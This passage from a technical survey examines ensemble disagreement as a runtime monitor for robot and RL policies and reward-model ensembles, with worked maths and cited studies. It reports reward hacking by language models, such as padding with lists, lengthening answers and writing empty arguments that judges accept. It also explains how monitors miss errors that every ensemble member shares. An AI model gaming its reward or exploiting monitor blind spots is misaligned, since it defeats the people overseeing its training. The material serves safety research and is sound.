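Setting an alarm threshold properly requires familiar test cases, to measure how often the alarm goes off for no reason, and unfamiliar or dangerous ones, to measure how many of them it catches. The familiar cases should not come from the training data, because ensemble members often agree unusually well on examples they have learned.

Many systems set the threshold using only familiar cases, for example at the 95th percentile of normal disagreement. *RESETTLE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did this with the training data of each robot policy it tested. It measured disagreement between two random samples from a single policy, not between ensemble members, and raised an alarm when disagreement exceeded the threshold at two decisions in a row. Each alarm triggered one corrective movement, based on a similar moment in a successful demonstration, and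 then the policy resumed control. On LIBERO-Plus, the set of altered robot tasks described earlier, this raised the success rates of three policies by 3.7 to 8.7 percentage points.

A threshold based on familiar cases limits false alarms, but disagreement may still stay below it when there is a real problem. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026) examines a training method that penalises an agent whenever an ensemble's disagreement exceeds a high percentile of its level on expert demonstrations. For one type of agent, disagreement often stayed below the threshold, so the agent received almost the same reward whatever it did.

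Adding another signal can reduce false alarms. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a monitor that checks whether the robot's observations are unusual and whether its proposed actions vary widely. When an alarm required both signals, the monitor still caught 91% of failures and raised far fewer false alarms than when either signal was enough. Allowing either signal to trigger an alarm gave earlier warnings, so it may be the better choice when a failure could injure someone.

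The designer also has to decide what an alarm does:

| Response | When it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The robot can wait safely where it is | Stopping may itself be dangerous, for example between closing lift doors |
| Hand over to a simpler controller | The simpler controller can handle the current state | It may take over from a position it can't recover from |
| Ask a person | There is time for an answer, or the robot can stop first | Frequent false alarms may teach people to ignore it |

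*WISER-RL* (2026) describes a system that switches to a second controller the first time disagreement passes the threshold and keeps using it for the rest of the episode. This prevents rapid switching, but after a false alarm the system cannot return to the original policy until the episode ends.

### An early test with lava

Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, tested whether ensembles could avoid familiar dangers in new environments. Their simplest environment was a grid of 25 squares with one goal and one square of lava. The agent earned 1 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for entering the lava. Entering the lava counted as a catastrophe, and running out of time as an acceptable failure. In a harder version, the agent could see only nearby squares and had to uncover the map as it moved.

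Kenton and colleagues found that a single DQN still entered the lava in some new grids after training on 1,000 others. They also trained nine DQNs from different starting weights and chose the action with the highest average value. This reduced catastrophes significantly, even when the agents had trained on only a few grids. In one example, a member acting alone would have walked into the lava, but the agent avoided it by using the average of all nine. The ensemble had nine times as much training as the single network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of averaging.

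They also trained a separate network to recognise and block catastrophic actions. This reduced catastrophes too, but when trained on more than 100 grids, the agent reached the goal less often than an ordinary DQN, possibly because the blocker was too cautious.

In CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent has to reach a coin without falling into lava, neither a majority vote nor an average of several agents' policies clearly reduced catastrophes on new levels. Kenton and colleagues trained five agents on each of four sets of levels, containing 10, 25, 50 and 200 levels. OATML, the Oxford research group that ran the study, suspects that combining the agents made their behaviour incoherent over time. In a vote, for example, one group of agents might start a run-up and a different group might end it too soon.

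The agents' value estimates were still useful as a warning. Kenton and colleagues combined them into one number,

U = αμ + βσ,

where μ is the average of the five agents' estimates of future reward, σ is their standard deviation, and α and β are weights. They then tested how well U predicted a catastrophe within a given number of steps on 1,000 new levels. For agents trained on ten levels, including the spread σ gave better predictions of a catastrophe on the next step than using the average alone. It helped less for a window of ten steps, and also for agents that had trained on more levels.

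The benefit is lost with more training levels, which fits the idea that disagreement reflects gaps in the data. However, the result comes from one set of five agents for each number of training levels, and the error bars show only variation among test levels, not how much the result would change with newly trained agents.

### How disagreement compares with other detectors

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, compared eight methods for detecting faults in a simulated moon landing. They trained one DQN to land and introduced nine faults, including noisy sensors, a stuck engine and altered physics. Each fault began 166 steps into a 500-step recording, and they tested each in 20 episodes.

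In the table below, the ranking score is roughly the chance that the detector rates a faulty moment as more abnormal than a normal moment at the same point in the episode. Guessing would score 0.5. The false-alarm rate is measured with the threshold set low enough to catch 95% of faulty moments. The delay uses each detector's own threshold and counts a missed fault as 334 steps.

| Detector | What it measures | Ranking score | False alarms | Average delay in steps |
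|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | Distance between the next state and an ensemble's closest prediction | 0.874 | 38% | 272 |
| Time-series features | Unusual patterns over recent steps | 0.839 | 38% | 49 |
| Kernel density | Rarity of the state in normal data | 0.730 | 61% | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | Spread among predictions of the next state | 0.720 | 64% | 132 |
| Autoencoder | Error in rebuilding the state from a compressed version | 0.705 | 67% | 130 |
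| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the normal average | 0.649 | 74% | 109 |
| Lyapunov divergence | Speed at which similar trajectories separate | 0.539 | 74% | 262 |
| Cumulative sum | Small deviations added up over time | 0.495 | 81% | 146 |

Disagreement came fourth, with a false-alarm rate that ranged from 6% for the easiest fault to 94% for the hardest. The best detector by ranking score also used an ensemble, but compared its predictions with what happened instead of with one another, which can expose an error that every member makes. That detector was slow to raise an alarm because Mittag and colleagues set its threshold at the highest score it had produced on normal validation data.

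The disagreement in this benchmark is among networks that predict the lander's next state, not among policies that choose actions. The results also come from one task and one trained policy. The faults are changes in the lander's sensors, controls or surroundings. Detecting them is not the same as detecting unsafe behaviour, because a robot can act dangerously in normal conditions or cope well with a noisy sensor.

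### A separate threshold for each skill

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes a robot arm with four separately trained skills: picking, placing, pulling and pushing. A language model proposes sequences of these skills, and a planner estimates whether each sequence would succeed. The language model sometimes proposes an impossible action, such as picking up the table. The picking skill was never trained on anything like that, so the planner can greatly overestimate the chance of success.

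Each skill has eight networks that estimate its chance of success. To catch these errors, the planner rejects an action if the variance of the eight estimates reaches a threshold. For each skill, Agia generated 100,000 impossible cases and found that the variances were about ten times as large as on the skill's training data. The chosen thresholds were 0.10 for picking, 0.12 for placing, 0.10 for pulling and 0.06 for pushing. If seven networks put the chance of picking up an object at 0 and one puts it at 1, the variance is 0.11, so the planner rejects the action.

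This check runs before the arm moves, so an alarm only requires a change of plan. But every planner Agia tested used the same check, so the results don't show how much it improved the robot's performance. The impossible cases were also extreme, and thresholds that separate them from ordinary cases may not catch a possible but unfamiliar action, such as picking up an unusually shaped box. The dissertation is from 2026, but this part of it first appeared in 2023.

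### Why most alarms are false

Even an apparently accurate alarm is usually wrong when danger is rare. Suppose one step in 1,000 is dangerous, and the alarm catches 90% of dangerous steps and goes off on 5% of safe ones. These are the expected results over 100,000 steps:

| | Dangerous steps | Safe steps |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 99,900 |
| Alarm | 90 | 4,995 |
| No alarm | 10 | 94,905 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms (about 1.8%) are real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. It would take about 3,300 independent safe steps without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low.

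The ratio would be much worse with the moon-landing results, where the detector caught 95% of dangerous steps but had a false-alarm rate of 64%. Only about one alarm in 680 would be real. The detector would need a higher threshold, which would make it miss more dangerous steps.

Requiring two alarms in a row, as Chen and colleagues do, can reduce false alarms. If each alarm were independent of the one before, the false alarm rate would fall from 5% to 0.25% and the catch rate from 90% to 81%. About a quarter of alarms would then be real. The improvement is likely to be smaller in practice, because a harmless but unusual situation, such as a freshly painted corridor, can cause disagreement for many steps.

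The acceptable number of false alarms depends on the response to each alarm. If the robot makes one decision a second, a 5% rate means 180 false alarms an hour. A person could not answer that many calls, but the robot could slow down briefly each time. A designer can therefore set a low disagreement threshold for slowing down and a higher one for calling a person.

### Alarms that come too late

OATML notes that a jump in CoinRun can take about five steps to end in the lava, and the agent can't change course in mid-air. Kenton and colleagues' predictions were most accurate one step before the catastrophe, when usually only outside intervention could help. To avoid the lava on its own, the agent would need a warning before it jumped.

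The hospital robot has a similar problem near a staircase. If it travels at 1.5 metres per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared, it needs about 1.1 metres to stop. Waiting half a second for another alarm adds 0.75 metres, so disagreement has to rise while the robot is still at least 1.9 metres from the edge. A person who needs five seconds to respond can help only if the robot has already stopped.

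Many tests of alarms don't measure whether the alarm comes in time to be useful. *WISER-RL* reports ranking scores of 0.79 to 0.97 for telling failed episodes from successful ones, but these scores use the highest disagreement reached at any point in the episode. A peak after the robot has dropped an object counts as much as one before the drop. A stricter test would count a failure as caught only if the alarm came early enough for the planned response to work.

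A detector can also be trained to recognise an approaching failure while one of the robot's skills can still correct it, as *Skill-Space Shooting for Autonomous Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) describes. This detector uses both the robot's observations and its upcoming actions, so it can warn before the situation looks unusual.

### Specialists that disagree by design

In a specialised ensemble, disagreement may reflect the design rather than a lack of knowledge. Leem and Kim's traders are an extreme case. If each trader always voted for its own action, as the paper's printed reward formula implies, the vote entropy would always be at its maximum of 1.10 and would give no information about the market.

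Specialists for different parts of the reward can also disagree when both are right. If the delivery learner and the collision learner disagree at the junction, the robot faces a trade-off there, but the junction may still be familiar.

Pavlitska, Keskin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Uncertainty Estimates from Mixtures of Experts for Semantic Segmentation*, measured disagreement between specialists in image recognition, not reinforcement learning. They trained one network to label the contents of urban street scenes and another to label the contents of motorway scenes, then trained a gate to combine their outputs. They measured disagreement as the average squared difference between each specialist's output and the combined output. Of the three main uncertainty measures they tested, disagreement was the least well calibrated, both on ordinary scenes and on ambiguous roads that were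 in neither training set. The entropy of the predicted labels was generally the most reliable.

Disagreement did better when Pavlitska and colleagues corrupted the images with noise, blur and other effects. It then separated correct predictions from errors better than any of the mixture's other measures. This may be because corruption affects both specialists, whereas an ordinary motorway scene is unfamiliar only to the urban one.

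The gate's uncertainty could not replace disagreement as a warning, because the entropy of its weights was almost the same for familiar and unfamiliar roads. A gate can confidently choose a specialist for a situation that neither the gate nor the specialist has learned to handle.

Experts that train together may be less affected because they don't have separate training sets. *EMoE* (2025) proposes using disagreement among the experts in an image-generating mixture to detect prompts that its training data covered poorly. But experts in such a mixture can still take on different roles, which would make some disagreement normal.

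### Two possible remedies

A monitor can compare disagreement with its normal level in similar states:

z(s) = (d(s) − m(s)) / k(s),

where d(s) is the current disagreement, and m(s) and k(s) are its average and standard deviation in similar familiar states. Suppose the specialists' vote entropy averages 0.6 in lifts, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 0.1 in corridors, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A reading of 0.5 is then slightly below normal for a lift but eight standard deviations above normal for a corridor.

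Researchers have tested parts of this idea, but apparently not in a specialised ensemble of reinforcement learning policies. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, the monitor that required both signals worked best overall with a threshold that changed during the task. Mittag and colleagues found that disagreement tended to be higher late in a landing even without a fault, so a fixed threshold could cause a false alarm near the end of a normal landing.

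The method is less reliable when there are no similar states to compare with. If the robot enters a building site, comparing the site to the nearest matching corridor could give a misleading normal level of disagreement. The monitor therefore also needs to measure how far the current state is from anything familiar. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, combining disagreement with a measure of closeness to the training data predicted errors better overall than disagreement alone.

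The other remedy is to keep a small redundant ensemble inside each specialist. When the lift specialist is in control, the monitor compares several copies of it and ignores the corridor and ward specialists. The copies all learned to handle lifts, so disagreement among them is better evidence that this lift is unusual. If the gate mistakenly chooses the corridor specialist inside a lift, that specialist's copies may disagree because none of them trained in lifts, which could also expose the mistake.

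Agia's robot arm used a version of this, with several value estimates for each skill but only one policy. The benefit of that version has not been measured. A direct test would use both kinds of monitor on the same specialists and compare how many failures each detects in time at the same false-alarm rate.

The computation required is an obstacle, since three specialists with five copies each require 15 networks. Distilling the copies from one trained specialist, as Weltevrede and colleagues did with their student networks, would reduce the training needed. But students of one teacher may all learn its mistakes, and they would then agree in the situations where the robot needs a warning.

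## When the members agree and are wrong

Disagreement reveals only the errors that members make separately. If every member makes the same mistake, their average repeats it and their outputs stay just as close together. Afrin and Shihab (2026) worked out how an ensemble's error divides between shared and separate mistakes in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. They studied networks that score a language model's answers, but the same algebra applies to robots that estimate action values.

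### Two parts of the error

Suppose five robots estimate the value of turning left in many different states. In each state, robot j's error is

eⱼ = c + uⱼ,

where c is the same for all five robots and uⱼ belongs to robot j alone. All these parts are independent of one another, and each averages zero over the states. The robots' average estimate is then wrong by c plus the average of the separate parts. Averaging shrinks the separate parts but leaves c as it was, so for J robots

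variance of the average's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J.

Disagreement here is the average squared distance between the robots' estimates and their mean. Subtracting the mean from an estimate removes c, because both contain it. That leaves

expected disagreement = (1 − 1/J) × Var(u).

If each robot's error has a variance of 1, then Var(c) equals ρ, the correlation between any two robots' errors, and Var(u) equals 1 − ρ. For five robots, this gives:

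| Correlation ρ | Variance of the average's error | Disagreement | Equivalent number of independent robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ). The two middle columns add up to 1 in every row, so if each robot's accuracy stays the same, any fall in disagreement means an equal rise in the variance of the average's error. Disagreement can also fall because every robot has improved, and we can't tell from the disagreement alone which has happened.

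*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies the same formula to nine language models that judged about 1,000 items. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges were worth only 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one if their errors had been independent. They also tended to make the same kind of mistake. In 51% of the errors on those items, the judge wrongly chose the label "contradiction", which was correct for only 16.5% of all items.

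A shared error changes a decision only if it differs between actions. If all five robots overestimate left, right and waiting by 2, they still choose the best action. If just one robot rates every action 2 points higher than the others do, the disagreement grows, but the same action still has the highest average.

### Why the scores cannot reveal a shared error

Suppose all the hospital robots trained at night and correctly learned to value going left at 6.39. By day, when the trolley is there more often, going left is worth only 4.68, less than going right, and every robot overestimates it by 1.71. The robots' outputs are the same by day as at night, so their votes, average and disagreement are too. No calculation that uses only these outputs can detect that going left has become a mistake.

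Afrin and Shihab prove that this holds for any ensemble. They write the score that member j gives to an answer a as

rⱼ(a) = q(a) + bⱼ + eⱼ(a),

where q is the answer's true quality, bⱼ is the member's constant tendency to score high or low, and eⱼ is its remaining error. Now take any function h(a) that averages zero, add it to the true quality and subtract it from every member's error. The two changes cancel, so every score stays the same, although the shared error is now different. The scores therefore fit both descriptions equally well. Adding members doesn't help, because h can be subtracted from their errors too.

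Detecting a shared error therefore requires either an assumption about how the errors behave or evidence from outside the ensemble. For the robots, this evidence could come from a collision sensor, a count of recent trolleys or a person watching the corner. The best-ranked detector in the simulated moon landing used outside evidence by comparing predictions with what happened. The proof also applies when all the members have learned the same wrong goal.

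An outside check has errors of its own. Suppose a stronger language model's scores are treated as the true quality of each answer, but they contain random errors with a variance of 0.5. Each of these errors shifts the apparent error of every member by the same amount, so it looks like a shared mistake. If the ensemble's average had an error variance of 0.20, it would appear to be 0.70, while the disagreement between members would not change.

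Afrin and Shihab propose measuring the ensemble's errors against two checks separately and calculating how the two sets of measurements vary together. If the two checks make unrelated mistakes, the extra variance cancels. In a simulation where the correct answer was 0.625, this method came within 0.002 of it at every noise level. Real checks may make related mistakes, especially if both are language models. Afrin and Shihab consider the method most credible when the checks work in different ways, such as an exact test of the answer and a separate judge.

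Guaranteeing a limit on the error can also take a lot of data. They tried this for school mathematics problems, using 80 pairs of answers. The margin they had to add for the small sample was about 0.61, while the typical estimated variance was 0.017, so the guarantee was valid but useless. They calculate that a useful one would need roughly 100,000 pairs.

### How optimisation finds shared errors

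Shared errors do more harm when a system searches for high scores. In language model training, the scores often come from a reward model, a network that learns to rate answers from human comparisons between them. As with action values, the highest of several uncertain scores is often an overestimate.

Afrin and Shihab analyse the simplest kind of search, in which a language model writes K answers and the system keeps the one with the highest average score. If very large errors are no more common than in a normal distribution, the chosen answer is overrated on average by at most

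√(2v ln K),

apart from any constant offset. Here v is the variance of the average's error. With K = 32 and five members whose errors are independent, v is 0.20 and the limit is 1.18. With a correlation of 0.8, v is 0.84 and the limit is 2.41, not much better than the 2.63 for a single member. Searching through 1,024 answers instead of 32 raises 2.41 to 3.41. These figures are upper limits, and they don't cover a language model that keeps changing during training, whose new answers may produce larger errors.

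Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, calculate how an error in the reward affects the trained policy. Developers usually penalise a language model for moving away from its starting behaviour, and a constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/λ), where r is the reward, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the reward model overrates one answer by 1 point and scores another correctly. With λ = 1, the error multiplies the overrated answer's probability relative to the other's by 2.7. With λ = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000.

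Averaging several reward models leaves mainly the overratings that they share, and training pushes the language model towards them.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that human reviewers face a similar problem when AI agents carry out safety research, because training the agents to win approval leaves mainly the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. They also expect the agents to make more similar errors than human researchers do, because the agents share weights, data and training methods. They don't measure either effect.

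### From five reward models to a panel of evaluators

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) ran an early large test in *Helping or Herding?*. They trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then turned each into five reward models, again with different seeds. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. They disagreed much more about the answers of a language model that had been trained to score highly on one of them, particularly when the reward models came from different original models.

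Eisenstein and colleagues then built ensembles of five reward models. In one test, they used the reward models to pick the best of several summaries, and a larger reward model compared each pick with an ordinary summary. The picks won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble built from one original model, and 90% with an ensemble built from five. Differences introduced early in training therefore helped more than those introduced late.

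Even the more varied ensembles had faults that all their members shared. When a language model was trained to be helpful, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%, both with the ensemble and with three of its members. Only about 8% of answers in the human comparisons were lists, and people preferred them no more often than they rejected them. When a model was trained for summary quality, its summaries doubled in length. When it was trained for factual accuracy, its summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which gave it fewer chances to be wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training had moved the models so far from the original data that all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong way.

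The choice of judge also affected the results. The larger reward model, which was trained on the same human comparisons as the ensembles, found less reward hacking than a separate language model that was not trained on them. A judge trained on the same data as an ensemble can share its faults.

Reward models from a single research team might be unusually alike. Rentschler and Roberts tested evaluators from several developers in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (January 2026). They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on school mathematics problems without giving it the correct answers. An evaluator read each solution and answered the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". At first the model evaluated itself, and its accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, close to that of a model trained with the correct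 answers.

With much longer training, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The model had learned to write solutions that repeated the final answer or insisted that this answer was the only logical conclusion. Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the judgements of four evaluators: the model itself and versions of Llama, SmolLM and Mistral. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The model had again found empty arguments that most of the evaluators accepted.

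A small amount of outside evidence worked better. Rentschler and Roberts returned to the self-evaluating model and showed it the correct answer in 10% of its evaluations. Accuracy then remained stable. When they showed it the answer in only 1%, accuracy fell slightly. This method requires some problems with known answers, and they didn't combine it with the four evaluators.

### The case for varied and merged models

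The best theoretical argument for ensembles comes from Monteiro Paes and colleagues. They prove that as more reward models are averaged, the trained language model's true reward approaches the level it would reach with a perfect reward model. The shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of reward models, so a hundred models leave about a tenth of the shortfall left by one. However, the proof assumes that the reward models are right on average, which rules out a lasting shared error. Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave that case to future work, but they suggest that collecting the strength of each preference might reduce errors at the source. Reward models usually learn which of two answers people prefer but not by how much, so the size of a score can be badly wrong even when the ranking is right.

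Afrin and Shihab found a modest practical benefit from using several judges. A small language model wrote 32 solutions to each of 120 mathematics problems, and up to five judges chose among them. Five judges picked a correct solution 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge did (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), and they overrated their choices less. None of five other rules for combining the judges' scores, including taking the lowest score and giving more weight to judges with less correlated errors, was clearly better than a plain average. The plain average picked a correct solution for 10% of the problems, although about 37% had one among the 32. The results may differ for a stronger language model, since this one rarely solved a problem.

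Another option is to merge varied members into a single network. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) start with a mixture-of-experts reward model that has one permanently active expert and seven others that a gate can select. After training, they average the eight experts' weights into one ordinary network, giving the permanent expert 75% of the weight. They used this network to train TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, and compared it with ensembles of four reward models. Merged models that had used four or six selected experts at a time before merging generally reached higher "gold" scores, the paper's stand-in for true quality, than the ensembles did. They also needed no more compute to run than a single reward model.

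Gold scores still fell after reaching a peak, so merging reduced reward hacking but did not end it. The results also depended on the permanent expert's share. When that share was 10%, the reward kept rising late in training while the gold score fell. The gold scores came from a larger reward model trained on the same human preferences. Models of this kind missed some reward hacking in Eisenstein and colleagues' tests. It is not clear how merging could remove a fault that all eight experts learned from those preferences.

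### Joint failures in classifiers and medical language models

Two studies from 2026 measured shared errors directly, one in classifiers and the other in language models that answered medical questions. Neither used reinforcement learning to combine the members' outputs. In *Harnessing Disagreement*, McDonnell, Singh and colleagues (2026) paired two classifiers that rate the severity of possible network attacks. One was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and the other compared each case with the five most similar past cases. Each was wrong in just under 20% of 82,332 test cases. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong in 3.8% of cases, but both were wrong in 13.4%.

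Rating an attack as less severe than it is can be dangerous, because the attack may then go unexamined. The system made 1,793 such mistakes, and the classifiers agreed in 1,625 of them (90.6%). A monitor that checked for disagreement would have missed all 1,625. The percentage is this high partly because the system used the more severe rating whenever the classifiers disagreed, which removed most of the dangerous mistakes that came with disagreement. The published figures imply that, without this rule, the classifiers would have agreed in about 41% of such mistakes.

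McDonnell and colleagues also compared two versions of the random forest. The larger one was slightly more accurate, but it disagreed with the other classifier less often (13.8% of cases instead of 15.3%). Disagreement triggers the more severe rating, so with fewer disagreements, dangerous mistakes rose from 1.83% to 2.18% of cases. Hospital readmission data showed changes in the same direction, but most were very small. A more accurate member can therefore make a system that relies on disagreement less safe, although two comparisons don't establish how often this happens.

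In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 34 language models 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. They also formed four teams of three models, with each team deciding by majority vote. On average, all three members chose the same wrong answer on 5.9% of questions, and on 6.5% when every model received the same reference text. One team combined large models from three developers. With the reference text, it was wrong on 13% of questions, and its members were unanimous on about 70% of those. On average, the teams did no better than their best member.

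Without reference text, all 34 models got at least two of the same questions wrong, and on one of these, 33 chose an answer that could have seriously harmed a patient. Adding more models of this kind would be unlikely to help with such questions. Average accuracy did rise, from 73.5% to 94.1%, when doctors supplied a short explanation of the relevant evidence. The doctors knew the correct answers when they wrote these explanations, so this is the largest gain that outside evidence could be expected to produce, and a hospital would see a smaller one in practice.

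### Faults that a gate or an average hides

A fault can also escape notice when only one member has it. Suppose a gate gives the lift specialist sole control, and that specialist treats a half-open door as open. The corridor specialist might have stopped, but the system never queries it, so there is no disagreement to measure. Keeping several copies of the lift specialist, as suggested earlier, would expose the fault only if the copies didn't all share it.

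Fu and Xue describe the same danger in reward models. One expert may learn to reward something superficial, such as length, and the gate may keep choosing that expert for certain prompts. The language model can then exploit the expert's fault without any other expert lowering the score. This was one of their reasons for adding a permanent expert and merging the rest. But their experiments don't clearly confirm the explanation. When six selected experts ran at a time, the version that kept its gate generally improved throughout training, while the merged version reached a higher peak and then declined.

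Members can also disagree, and averaging can then hide the one that is right. Suppose four robots put the risk of a collision at 1%, a fifth has seen the trolley and puts it at 90%, and the system brakes when the average exceeds 20%. The average is 18.8%, so the system doesn't brake. The robots disagree strongly, so a monitor could have raised an alarm, but the average alone doesn't show the disagreement.

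McDonnell and colleagues found that averaging the two classifiers' probabilities produced dangerous mistakes in 4.80% of cases, compared with 2.18% when the system used the more severe rating. In about 2,160 cases, then, one classifier had given a high enough rating but the averaged rating was too low. However, the more severe rating is often wrong. The full system, which also sent some uncertain cases to a person, gave exactly the right rating in 73.6% of cases, compared with 80.8% for averaging.

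A team can also miss a danger because each member leaves it to the others. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents write software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, software written by a team of nine agents had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than software written by one agent. The teams were less likely to test the complete program, to notice harm and to fix the harm they noticed. Across the five Claude models tested, these differences accounted for about 84% of the gap on this task, but the link was weaker when the agents built a news recommender. Reviewing one another's work didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and give the whole team a written safety specification.

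## Exposing goals that training left undecided

When every member of an ensemble has learned the same wrong goal, comparing their outputs can't reveal the mistake. A designer can instead look for other goals that fit the training equally well, then find out which of them was intended. Much of the experimental work uses CoinRun, the platform game in which ensembles were also tested on whether they avoid lava.

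### A coin that never moved

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which also ended the level. An agent that learned to go right therefore earned the same reward as one that learned to reach the coin. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level.

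An ensemble whose members differ only in seed would probably miss this. The reward fits both goals, so what an agent learns depends on which goal is easier for its network and training method. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour goals that rely on simpler features or give more frequent signs of progress, and an agent can go right without recognising a coin. Members with the same design share these tendencies, and Langosco and colleagues found the same behaviour across several seeds.

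The researchers did find a conflict inside a single agent. They used PPO, which trains an actor to choose actions and a critic to estimate the value of states. The critic gave high values near the end wall whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made that wall passable, the actor went straight through it in all 114 cases, leaving the states that the critic valued most. Comparing the actor with the critic would have revealed this disagreement, but both had learned wrong goals.

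The simplest remedy is more varied training. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. But the designer has to know what to vary, and a little variety isn't always enough. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the top right corner, then let the cheese's position vary within a growing region around that corner. The agents kept using location as a shortcut until the region was quite large.

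### Making members differ on purpose

If the designer doesn't know what to vary, unlabelled data from the new setting can help. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes a method, DivDis, that trains one network with several heads. Every head has to fit the labelled training data, but the heads must also answer differently on the unlabelled data. Training minimises

error on labelled data + λ₁ × mutual information + λ₂ × regulariser,

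where λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance. Mutual information measures how much one head's answers on the unlabelled data reveal about another's.

In the hospital, two heads might judge from a picture whether the robot has reached its goal. In the old building, every desk is at the far end of a corridor, so "at the desk" and "at the far end" both fit all the labelled pictures. Suppose each head answers yes to half of the pictures from a new building. Their mutual information is 0 if their answers are unrelated, and ln 2, or about 0.69, if they always agree or always disagree, so reversing another head's answers is no better than copying them. The regulariser rules out trivial solutions, such as a head that gives every new picture the same answer.

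A second stage finds the pictures on which the heads disagree most, obtains labels for some of them, and keeps the head that gets the most right. One labelled picture of a desk halfway down a corridor could be enough to make the choice.

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) describes another approach, which trains separate models and penalises them for responding to the same features of the input. Both methods end by picking one member. Averaging the members would make little sense when training has deliberately given some of them the wrong goal.

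### ACE on CoinRun

Armstrong and colleagues applied this idea to reinforcement learning with ACE, a proprietary algorithm. Their agent first learned on ordinary levels with the coin at the right. It then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without reward information, moving mainly right and recording the first 50 steps of each. ACE compared these recordings with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for reaching the coin.

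A "prudent" version of the agent maximised the average of the two. For the other version, a person looked at one typical high-scoring image for each candidate and chose the coin. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on the new levels, using ACE's own estimate of the chosen reward. Armstrong and colleagues tested the trained agents on 50,000 levels:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
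|---|---|
| Simple rule that always moves or jumps right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both rewards | 65.42% |
| ACE, after one human choice | 71.70% |

Always going right collects the coin by accident in more than half of the levels, so the standard agent's 59.13% doesn't show that it had learned to pursue the coin. The standard agent beat this simple rule by only 3.6 points, while the full ACE agent beat it by 16.2 points. In one level, the standard agent kept jumping against the end wall with the coin behind it, while the ACE agent went back for the coin.

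The ACE agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. Armstrong and colleagues don't compare it with an agent trained on randomly placed coins with the true reward, so it is unclear how many of these failures came from pursuing the wrong goal and how many from monsters and pits. ACE also had extra practice on the new kind of level. Giving the standard agent the same practice with the "go right" reward would show whether the extra practice affected the result.

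The method also depends on someone choosing correctly. Here the choice was easy because there were only two candidates and a picture of each showed the difference. If the intended goal isn't among the candidates, a person can only choose between wrong ones. Averaging the candidates avoids the choice but works best when one route can satisfy both. For example, a hospital robot can't head for a desk to its left and the far end to its right at the same time.

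### An imitator that asks when its models differ

An agent can ask for help whenever plausible alternatives would lead to different actions, instead of choosing a goal in advance. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) presents an agent that does this while learning to imitate a demonstrator, such as a person driving the robot. The agent receives no reward.

The agent starts with many models of how the demonstrator might behave, each with a weight for how plausible it is. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the agent multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to that action, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. It ranks the models by weight and keeps the nth model if

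wₙ ≥ α × (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ),

where α is a small number set by the designer. A smaller α keeps more models.

The agent then gives each action the lowest probability that any kept model assigns to it, and uses the remaining probability to ask the demonstrator. Suppose three equally plausible models predict the choice at the junction:

| | Left | Right | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | |
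| Model 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
| Model 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | |
| Agent | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

An agent that averaged the models would go left 47% of the time and right 53%, and would never ask for help. Under the minimum rule, the agent cannot take an action without help if even one model gives that action zero probability.

If the agent asks and the demonstrator goes left, the weights become 0.50, 0.43 and 0.07. With α = 0.1, the third model drops out. At the next identical junction, the agent goes left with probability 0.6, goes right with probability 0.3 and asks with probability 0.1.

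### What the guarantee covers

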